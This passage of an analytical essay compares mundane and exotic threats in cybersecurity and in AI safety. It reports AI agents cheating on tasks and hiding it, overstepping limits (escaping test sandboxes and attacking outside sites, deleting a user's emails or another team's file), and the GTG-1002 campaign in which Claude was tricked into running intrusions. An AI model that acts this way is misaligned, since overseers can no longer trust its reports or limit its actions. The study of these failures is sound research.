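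Grimes's method has trouble with attacks that a company hasn't suffered yet. He acknowledged this and gave the example of SQL Slammer, a worm that infected most of the vulnerable database servers on the internet within ten minutes in 2003. He also played down two-factor logins, because he thought they would not have stopped the most serious recent attacks at most companies. That may have been true in 2015, but a company that waited for its own records to change before adding a second factor could have suffered a serious breach first. In 2021, attackers got into Colonial Pipeline's network through an account protected only by a password.

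When Schneier (2015) recommended the paper on his blog, one reader asked whether anybody could estimate the probabilities and costs reliably. A large company probably can for common attacks, but its own records are almost useless for an attack that happens once in 20 years, so it has to rely on other organisations' experience.

### What the next dollar buys

Suppose breach counts were perfect. A company would still need to know how much each further investment would reduce its losses:

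loss averted = breaches per year × mean loss per breach × share of those breaches that the investment prevents

Take an imaginary company that already has good email filters, security keys and a procedure for checking invoices. It has another $50,000 a year to spend and can put it into any one of three defences:

| Route | Breaches per year | Mean loss | Expected annual loss | Share prevented by the next $50,000 | Loss averted |
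|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.6 | $1 million | $600,000 | 5% | $30,000 |
| Known flaws | 0.3 | $1 million | $300,000 | 20% | $60,000 |
| Tampered supplier software | 0.05 | $4 million | $200,000 | 40% | $80,000 |

Phishing causes 63% of this company's breaches and the largest expected loss, but spending more on it would prevent less loss than it costs because the company has already bought the most effective protection. Defending against tampered software is the best investment, even though it causes only 5% of breaches, because the company has done nothing about it and could start with a simple measure such as blocking unnecessary outgoing connections from its servers.

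The ranking would have been different before the company had any protection against phishing. If phishing then cost it $3 million a year and the first $50,000 of spending cut that by half, that spending would have prevented $1.5 million in losses a year, far more than any other option. "Start with the basics" is therefore good advice for a company that lacks them, but it doesn't follow that the basics should get every later dollar too.

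The result depends heavily on the last percentage. If the defence against tampered software prevented only 10% of such breaches, it would avert $20,000 and patching would be the best choice. Studies of controls rarely measure what an additional dollar achieves, so a real company would have to guess this percentage. It would also have to guess how many exotic breaches go uncounted and how much a rare disaster would cost.

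The strongest evidence for spending more on defence against mundane attacks is that so many organisations still have obvious gaps, such as accounts with no second login factor and unpatched flaws listed in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. The frequency of these attacks is weaker evidence. For an organisation with such gaps, the next dollar is probably better spent on mundane attacks than on sophisticated ones.

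An attack can also be rare in breach data because companies already defend against it. Grimes wrote that attackers used to concentrate on unpatched operating systems, but turned to other programs as companies got better at patching those systems. By 2015 he described operating system patches as lower risk. Two years later, WannaCry and NotPetya exploited a missing Windows patch. A company that looked only at its recent breaches might have concluded that it could safely neglect Windows updates, even though those updates were why it had so few breaches.

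The same may be true of exotic attacks. Browser zero-days have become less common partly because browser makers spent years making them harder to use, and it would be a mistake to cut that work because the count fell. But this argument can justify almost any budget, since anyone can credit an expensive product with preventing attacks that never came. Some attacks are rare for other reasons, as Schneier argued in New Internationalist about terrorism, which he said few people want to commit and is hard to carry out. To tell whether a defence is what makes an attack rare, a defender needs evidence such as records of blocked attempts, or the experience of similar organisations without the defence.

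### A small firm, a software supplier and a dissident

A dental practice with reused passwords and an old VPN gateway should fix those first. Criminals who want money have little reason to use a secret flaw against it, and the practice couldn't afford staff to look for one. It can still get some cheap protection from exotic attacks by choosing products that update themselves and keeping a backup offline.

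A software supplier that considers only its own losses will spend too little on preventing tampered updates, because its records don't show what its customers lose. If a tampered update would cost the supplier $10 million and its customers $500 million, reducing the annual chance of one from 1% to 0.5% is worth $50,000 a year to the supplier and $2.5 million a year to its customers. A ranking of the supplier's past breaches wouldn't help much either, because few suppliers have had even one attack like the one on SolarWinds.

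People whom governments want to spy on can't count on the attacker moving to an easier victim. On 1 October 2018, Citizen Lab reported that Pegasus spyware had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada, and linked the infection to the Saudi government. Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, can read messages on the phone itself, so a strong password doesn't protect against it. Abdulaziz had been discussing a campaign against the Saudi crown prince with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi on WhatsApp. The day after the report, Khashoggi was murdered in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. Nobody has established that the surveillance led to the murder, but the case shows why financial losses are a poor measure of what such targets have at stake.

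Even these targets need basic defenses, because a dissident who prepared only for Pegasus would still be easy to hack with ordinary phishing. The $1,000 campaign against Tibetan activists used phishing, and so did APT28 against journalists and politicians.

### Research that protects people who never pay for it

A company that decides not to study zero-days can still benefit when somebody else does, because once a researcher finds a flaw and the vendor releases a patch, every user can install it. Investigating one victim can also uncover many others. In 2009, Citizen Lab's work on an intrusion at the Tibetan exile government exposed an espionage campaign that reached government agencies and civil society groups in 103 countries.

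Maschmeyer and colleagues describe public threat reports as a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from using them and one person's use leaves no less for others. Markets usually provide too little of such goods because whoever pays for them gets only a small part of the benefit. A clinic may be right to spend nothing on hunting for unknown flaws even if society spends too little on it. Governments are an awkward source of funding for research on attacks against dissidents because they carry out many of the attacks themselves. Maschmeyer and colleagues therefore look mainly to charitable foundations and independent researchers.

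This weakens Mickens's complaint about academics who study far-fetched threats. Companies already have a commercial reason to work on common attacks against paying customers, while a university can study a rare attack that has no market yet. But he had a point about passwords, because a login method that ordinary people can use safely would also benefit the public, and would probably help far more people than a defence for pacemakers. Research funders face the same question as the company with $50,000, and they can't answer it from the rarity of an attack alone.

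The benefits of finding a flaw also depend on what happens afterward. Virtualization Review's *Black Hat USA 2026 Research Roundup* (2026) reports that an automated system confirmed 14,090 flaws in open source projects in two months of 2026, nearly all of them previously unreported. Volunteers like the maintainer of XZ Utils will have to fix many of these, and users will have to install the fixes. Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, so an organisation that patches slowly may be worse off for a while. Finding exotic flaws and patching known ones are therefore more like two stages of the same job than competing uses of a budget.

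## Whether AI makes sophisticated attacks as cheap as mundane ones

Exotic attacks have been rare partly because few people can find an unknown flaw and turn it into a working exploit. If an AI model can do that work cheaply, past breach counts become a poor guide to future attacks, and a company may need to spend more on defences that it could once leave to governments and banks.

One view is that AI mainly helps attackers do familiar things faster and more often. The UK's NCSC leans this way in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), where it expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not to change their goals. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, goes further in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), saying that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". A more hopeful view is that AI will help defenders more than attackers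 in the end, because a software maker can search its own code before attackers do, and one fix protects everyone who installs it.

Most AI-assisted attacks recorded up to late 2026 used familiar methods at greater speed. Tests of the newest models suggest this may not last.

### What attackers asked Claude to do

For the 2026 edition of its report, Verizon worked with Anthropic on records of 793 attackers whom Anthropic had sanctioned for misusing Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic matched their activity to techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue. The median attacker sought help with about 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50. Among the techniques for getting into a network, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting vulnerabilities.

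Verizon then measured how unusual the techniques were by counting the malicious programs and hacking tools already known to use each one. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one such program or tool. Verizon concluded that AI's main effect so far is to automate and scale methods that defenders already know how to detect.

The 2.5% is a share of 9,897 observations, not of attackers. At most 247 observations involved rare techniques, but if each came from a different attacker, 31% of the attackers would have asked for one. A more serious problem is that ATT&CK classifies what an attacker does, not how widely known the means are. Breaking into a public-facing server is the same technique whether the flaw is a zero-day or has had a patch for two years, so an attacker could use AI to develop a zero-day without adding to Verizon's count of rare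 techniques.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is a longer analysis of much the same data, covering 832 accounts up to March 2026. Of these, 69% used Claude to develop malware or other tools, but only 6.5% used it to move through a victim's network. The share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. That rating combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm, so it doesn't measure how many attacks succeeded. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. In Verizon's version of the data, fewer than 1% of the attackers were rated high or critical.

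These records cover only Anthropic's models, and only accounts that the company caught and that had enough detail to classify. A careful group that disguised its purpose, or ran a freely available model on its own computers, would be missing. The data are good evidence that many attackers use AI for routine work, but weak evidence about what the most capable attackers do with it.

Requests for help don't show that the help made a difference. Attackers asked Claude for help with phishing more than with any other way of gaining first access, yet phishing's share of first access in Verizon's breach data has barely changed for several years. Verizon suggests that AI may help weaker groups write passable English without fooling more employees.

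### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

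The operators claimed to be security professionals testing clients' defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and several copies of Claude worked on them in parallel. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving use of the weakness.

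Nearly all the tools were ordinary, publicly available programs for security testing. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

Much of the campaign was therefore mundane in technique, but the effort involved would have been exotic before AI, because so many simultaneous intrusions would have needed a team of skilled people. Guru and colleagues found that GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, about the same number as dozens of medium-risk accounts, although it received their highest possible risk score. It differed from those accounts in that the AI linked the steps together and decided what to do next, which a count of techniques doesn't measure.

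### Zero-days developed with AI

Attackers have also begun using AI to develop technically exotic attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. The exploit gets past the second login factor in a popular system administration tool, and several criminals were planning to use it against many organisations at once.

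Google has high confidence that the criminals used an AI model, though it doesn't think they used its own, Gemini. Its evidence is the exploit's code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of AI-generated programs. The flaw they exploited came from a mistaken assumption in the targeted program's logic. Traditional scanning tools tend to miss such errors because they mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, while a language model can compare what the code does with what the programmer seems to have intended.

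The exploit worked only for an attacker who already had a valid username and password, so the exotic step depended on a mundane one. Google told the vendor about the flaw and may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals' errors would probably have interfered with it anyway.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes more ambitious efforts. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates ran Claude around the clock to look for flaws in security products and network devices. It found several previously unknown flaws in one major security product and confirmed them in its own lab. It also found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network devices in one month, though Anthropic doesn't say how many were real. One French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress and got into at least four websites.

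These cases support the claim that AI lowers the skill barrier, since one wouldn't normally expect a lone activist or a pair of students to run such a programme. But one of the students had interned at a security company, so they were not beginners. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and novel, so they don't show how common such attacks are. Anthropic is also the only source for much of the detail, and it has a commercial interest in its models appearing capable and well policed.

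Even in this selection, many attackers got in by ordinary means. Anthropic investigated several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, the group that published the European Commission's data, and found that most of their intrusions began with compromised credentials. AI made the next steps faster. One intruder went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

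### Tests on simulated networks

Criminals and spies may not have the best models. Apart from one case of illicit copying, Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models in the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Controlled tests therefore give a better idea than those operations of what attackers may be able to do next.

Much of the recent concern began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Guru and colleagues write that it can find and exploit flaws almost as well as the most skilled human researchers. Anthropic studied its offensive abilities before making it widely available. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model and called it a step up from earlier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

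AISI gives models individual security problems and estimates how long each would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of task the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI had previously estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview then solved all six of the longest problems, rated at eight to 12 hours, on every attempt, so the test was too easy to measure further progress.

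AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second range, which it did in three of ten attempts. But these networks had no active defenders, and the model started with access to them, so the results are only weak evidence that it could break into a well-run company unnoticed.

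The next test answered part of this objection. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted way through. The two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so an ordinary customer should not get the same results. The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

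Safeguards offer less protection once a similar model has open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that these models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten in most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, from December 2026, found that Kimi, whose weights came out in November, matched Anthropic's June model on three new cyber ranges. If the lag stays the same, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra by about the middle of 2027.

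### What victims and officials have seen

The most quoted figure on AI in actual breaches comes from IBM (2026), which reports that one in four malicious breaches was AI-enabled. That share is 56% higher than the year before, so the earlier share was about 16%. AI-enabled breaches cost an average of $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches.

The figure comes from the Ponemon Institute's study of 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Most of the AI-enabled attacks used either deepfake impersonation, in which AI imitates a real person's voice or face, or AI-enabled malware. A deepfake phone call is still pretexting, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of malicious breaches were exotic. The figure also depends on whether victims could tell that AI was involved. An employee may realise afterwards that a caller's voice was fake, but victims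 can seldom tell whether a person or a model wrote a well-written email or program. The cost comparison is between malicious attacks and an average that includes accidents, so it doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

IBM's survey period ended before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Verizon's breach data stop in October 2025. The evidence for the second half of 2026 is mainly officials' statements. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates by September, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had seen a comparable rise in exploitation by early November either, when the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents.

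Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were combining automated tools built for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Yet none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). More AI-assisted attacks don't necessarily mean more attacks in total, because some attackers may be using AI for intrusions they would have attempted anyway.

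AI models often use simple attacks. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. Martin reports that in most cases they got in with basic methods, such as reusing exposed credentials, much like the NSA hackers Joyce described.

### Which costs fall

The cost of an attack includes more than the cost of getting in. An intruder must also learn what is valuable, avoid discovery and turn the access into money or intelligence. Suppose a zero-day costs $100,000 to find and develop, a phishing campaign costs $2,000, and the rest of the operation costs $50,000 either way:

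| Situation | Exotic attack | Mundane attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $150,000 | $52,000 | 2.9 |
| AI cuts the cost of getting in by 90% | $60,000 | $50,200 | 1.2 |
| AI cuts every cost by 90% | $15,000 | $5,200 | 2.9 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how exotic attacks could become nearly as cheap as mundane ones if AI mainly reduced the cost of finding flaws and writing exploits. If AI reduced every cost equally, mundane attacks would keep their advantage and both kinds would probably become more common. The cost of an exploit also matters less if the attacker can use it many times. A $100,000 zero-day used against 500 victims costs $200 per victim. Clop's mass thefts already relied on this kind of reuse, and the criminals in Google's case planned something similar.

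The evidence is strongest that AI has made finding flaws and writing exploits cheaper. Using a model is also cheap. At list prices, one long run on AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though none of these models completed The Last Ones. Some attackers pay nothing because they use stolen keys to other people's AI accounts. A French-speaking activist described by Anthropic ran a whole campaign on stolen keys for a month.

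AI has made some of the work of learning about targets easier. Google has seen attackers use it to map the departments and suppliers of large companies, and Claude sorted stolen data for the group GTG-1002. But people still chose that group's targets. Attackers may need information that isn't online to know which system's failure would stop a factory, or which official's email matters.

AI also helps attackers hide their tools. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware, and to rebuild the malware until the products no longer did. Rebuilding malware weakens defences that rely on recognising known files. It does less to hide what an intruder does inside a network, such as using an employee's account to log in to a server that the employee has never used. An AI agent that tries hundreds of logins in a few minutes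 may be easier to notice than a person who works slowly.

AI has probably changed cashing out the least. It can draft a ransom note, but the victim still has to pay. Verizon found that the median ransom payment fell slightly, from $150,000 to $139,875. If AI brings in many more extortionists, they may compete for the same victims' money. This limit doesn't apply to spies, who want information, or to attackers who only want to cause damage.

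### Why patching speed matters more

Defenders can use the same abilities. Horne said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had patched more than a thousand in one month. AISI spent two weeks using several models to search for flaws in a test copy of its research platform. It found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. IBM reports that companies using AI and automation for security had breach costs almost $2 million lower on average, but such companies may also be better run in other ways.

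The case that AI will help defenders more than attackers is weakest on patching, because finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. One likely reason is that a hospital can't let an AI agent change its systems without checking that they will still work, while an attacker can try again if something breaks. In IBM's study, more than half of the organisations used AI agents to detect and contain threats, but only 18% used them to manage vulnerabilities.

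A published patch can also help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. AI makes that work faster. Google saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. For a flaw that attackers learn about from its patch, the period of danger is:

days exposed = days until the patch is installed − days until a working exploit exists

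If an organisation takes 43 days to patch a flaw, the median for KEV flaws in Verizon's data, and attackers need 20 days to exploit it, the organisation is exposed for 23 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days and the organisation still takes 43, it is exposed for 41 days. Patching in ten days would reduce that to eight.

The NCSC now wants organisations to patch within hours and expose less to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Few organisations could patch everything that fast, but they could do it for a short list of systems that outsiders can reach. Taking unnecessary systems off the internet shortens that list and also protects those systems from remote attacks on flaws that have no patch yet.

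## Whether mundane AI harms argue against work on exotic AI failures

Most documented harms involving AI are mundane failures, with familiar causes such as error, bias, misuse or careless deployment. In an exotic failure, an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, in extreme cases by deceiving them or resisting correction. Some people conclude from the record of mundane harms that exotic failures deserve less effort, much as security practitioners argue from breach counts that defenders should worry less about zero-days. AI incident records are even weaker evidence for the conclusion about exotic failures than breach counts are for the one about zero-days, but they don't show that exotic failures are likely either.

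### What AI incident records contain

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which covers harms and near harms from AI systems in real-world use. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and editors give each event a number. Stanford University's AI Index counted 362 incidents for 2025, according to Globaia, which keeps its own list of AI failures. There were fewer than 100 a year until 2022. There is no comparable total for 2026 yet, but the numbering gives a rough idea of the pace. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) describes a batch that ended in October 2025, when the numbering had reached 1253. By mid-November 2026 it had reached 1828, so editors had added about 575 entries in little more than a year.

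Some of those events happened in earlier years. One entry from 2026 concerns a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021, after police allegedly relied on facial recognition. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) cautions that totals for past years keep changing for this reason.

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 entries added between May and July 2026 by theme:

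| Theme | New entries |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political influence and misinformation | 25 |
| Errors in legal, official and journalistic records | 19 |
| Robots and self-driving vehicles | 18 |
| Fake sexual images | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Decisions by public bodies and other institutions | 8 |
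| Employment, pricing and profiling | 5 |

Atherton warns readers not to treat these numbers as a measure of how often each harm occurs. Reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election prompted a search through older local coverage, and Kosovo ended up with 14 of the 25 political entries.

AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text, would be the most likely source of exotic failures. But in at least six of the 11 entries on agents and cybersecurity, people had used or tricked an AI system. One user reportedly got a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens by sending it instructions in Morse code. In another entry, which comes closer to an exotic failure, an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, despite her commands to stop. An ordinary malfunction could cause the same behaviour, so the case doesn't show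 that the agent had a goal of its own.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses language models to sort the same database by cause and type of harm. In an older version, 51% of incidents were intentional, and 329 of the 426 attributed to malicious actors were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. When the AI system itself was at fault, the tracker classified the overwhelming majority of cases as a lack of capability or robustness, meaning that the system wasn't good enough at its task or performed badly in unusual conditions.

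The severity ratings are less reliable. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Ranking kinds of AI incident by harm, as Cyentia ranked breaches by loss, would therefore be even harder than ranking them by number of incidents.

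The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to compile a much larger AI Incidents Monitor from news articles. It listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and about 18,935 in November. A hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to harm but didn't. The monitor includes some weak material, such as a Chinese minister's warning about AI. It also classed as an incident an anonymous, unverified report that Claude Fable 5 had replaced most of a software development workforce.

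### The case for putting present harms first

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make one version of this case in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect people to stay in control of AI, and they expect it to change the world about as gradually as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly to new technology. They regard catastrophic misalignment, the extreme form of exotic failure, as the most speculative risk they discuss.

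Their main argument is that an AI system has to prove reliable in less important decisions long before a company trusts it with critical ones, and that a system lacking common sense would fail at that earlier stage. They treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. They favor resilience, which means preparing society to absorb many kinds of failure, over restricting who can build powerful models.

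In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems because of the dangers they might pose. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, replied with the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors that the harms of AI are already here and come from the acts of people and companies. Their examples included exploited workers, data taken on a massive scale, and the concentration of power in a few hands. On this view, talk of a future machine with its own goals draws attention away from the companies responsible for harm today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* similarly argues, on behalf of poorer countries, that focusing on extinction leaves wealthy people "ignorant of actual suffering".

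Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a theory of how technology spreads as well as incident counts, and Gebru also relies on a judgement about who owes what to whom. Both arguments would still hold if the incident databases turned out to be badly skewed.

### The case for putting misalignment first

Researchers who put misalignment first argue from what a very capable system might do. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the usual argument to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. On this argument, a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and whatever the goal, the system would be more likely to achieve it if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. It might therefore act against people without malice, because they were in the way.

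The worst outcome would also be irreversible. Maersk rebuilt its network after NotPetya, and other companies could learn from the attack. The philosopher Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) as "the decisive moment of human history", after which there is no second attempt. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told CNN in 2023 that his concerns were different from Gebru's and that he did not consider hers "existentially serious".

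*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics of concerns about exotic AI failures, defends the general rule of risk management that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Its main target is an editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday because AI poses risks today. Present harms don't show how probable a catastrophe is, so the editorial's reason doesn't support its conclusion.

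But the rule is only a reason not to ignore the risk. It doesn't determine how much a funder should spend, and if people can choose the probability freely, a large enough disaster will justify any budget. The money must also reduce the risk. If we could learn little about later, more capable models from research on today's models, extra spending on that research might achieve very little, however bad the worst case was.

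### Harms that accumulate

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, questions the division between the two camps. The usual picture is a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, which she calls the decisive hypothesis. Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller AI harms gradually weaken institutions until another shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover.

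Suppose fake videos leave voters unable to agree on what has happened, automation puts many people out of work, and AI-assisted attacks keep interrupting public services. A country might survive any one of these, but if all three had weakened it, a banking crisis it would once have managed could bring down the government. On this account, fraud and misinformation are relevant to existential risk even if no AI system ever has a goal of its own. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had similarly argued that existing systems can worsen other existential risks.

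This would give the two camps a reason to work together, but the accumulative hypothesis has no more of a track record than the decisive one, since no society has collapsed in this way because of AI. Incident databases can't test it, because they record harms one at a time and don't measure whether institutions are getting weaker. Societies also adapt to repeated harms, as banks did to card fraud.

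### How far the comparison with breach data holds

Exotic attacks are rare in breach data, but they do appear there, and investigators know roughly what NotPetya and SolarWinds did. The worst AI failures have never happened, so they have no base rate. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe were the same every year. The four years since the release of ChatGPT have passed without one, which rules out only an annual chance above about 53%, at the usual 95% confidence level:

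(1 − 0.53)⁴ ≈ 0.05

Ruling out an annual chance above 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe. Four years without one don't support a high estimate either, since we would see the same record if the chance were zero.

Like breach counts, incident databases miss what nobody notices, including any AI system that deceives its users. But many mundane harms also go unnoticed. A job applicant rejected by a biased screening program will seldom find out why, which may be one reason employment, pricing and profiling made up only five of the 148 new entries. The gaps in the databases therefore also reduce the evidence for the harms that most concern Gebru.

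Incident databases also leave out most laboratory evidence by design. Only 2% of the incidents in MIT's older figures occurred before deployment. A model lying to its developers during a test normally does not count as an incident, although researchers who study exotic failures would consider it important.

A more serious difference is that most AI systems in these records could not have produced an exotic failure. A program that matches faces or generates fake videos cannot resist correction. Suppose a database contains 1,000 incidents, of which 980 involve such programs and 20 involve agents that can act on their own. If two of those 20 are exotic, the exotic share is 0.2% of all incidents but 10% of those involving agents. The second percentage becomes the more relevant one as companies hand more work to agents. Breach data have a milder version of this problem, because skilled human attackers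 have been able to carry out exotic attacks all along.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that companies will give agents more freedom only gradually, so small failures will come first and serve as a warning. This is a good reply for failures that show up in low-stakes work, but not for a system that behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise, since that system would pass every early trial. Much of the disagreement is about whether such a system is likely and whether developers could detect it.

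The two kinds of work compete less than the argument suggests. Limiting what an agent can delete, recording its actions, and requiring a person to approve anything irreversible would all help whether the agent is confused or deceptive. Other work addresses only one kind of failure, such as auditing a hiring program for racial bias or studying whether models hide their intentions. There, a funder has to compare what the next dollar would achieve in each area, as a company does with its security budget.

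### Agents that cheat on their tasks

Reward hacking, in which an AI system passes the checks on a task without achieving the task's purpose, falls between mundane and exotic failures. Its cause is often mundane, such as a badly designed check, and it usually does little harm. But the system is pursuing something its developers did not intend, and sometimes it conceals this.

In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published cheating rates for 20 models across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

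The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate on this test could be from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, and a strong model had the lowest rate. Greater capability therefore does not inevitably lead to cheating, which gives some support to the view that cheating is an engineering problem. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

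Other tests are less reassuring. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK's AISI found that all five leading models it tested cheated on security tasks, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. When the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had anyone to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

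Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents that saw the cheat still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that uses teams of agents would therefore do better to remove a cheat from their shared record than just mark it as rejected.

Simulated tests like these can show what a model does under particular conditions and whether changing one condition changes the behaviour, but not how often the behaviour happens in ordinary use or how much harm it would do there. The rate in a test could be too high, because researchers choose scenarios that make cheating tempting, or too low, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

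Cheating is also hard to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and therefore plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This works well for planted loopholes but can't count the ones nobody anticipated. NIST, the US standards agency, describes its cheating figures as a record of what its tool detected, not an absolute claim about any model.

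Some tests of AI agents have had effects outside the test. Faisal reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents working on a security benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes unauthorised online actions by agents in a British evaluation. AISI, which ran that evaluation, urged caution because its test design had played some part, and it saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. In October, agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of the research group Epoch AI. The agents in each case crossed a boundary people had set, but no case shows a system following a long-term plan of its own.

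There are also reports from ordinary use. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports from public posts, most about agents that did more than the user had asked or otherwise ignored what the user wanted. Software rated 79% of these reports negligible or minor and 3.4% severe, but nobody has verified the events.

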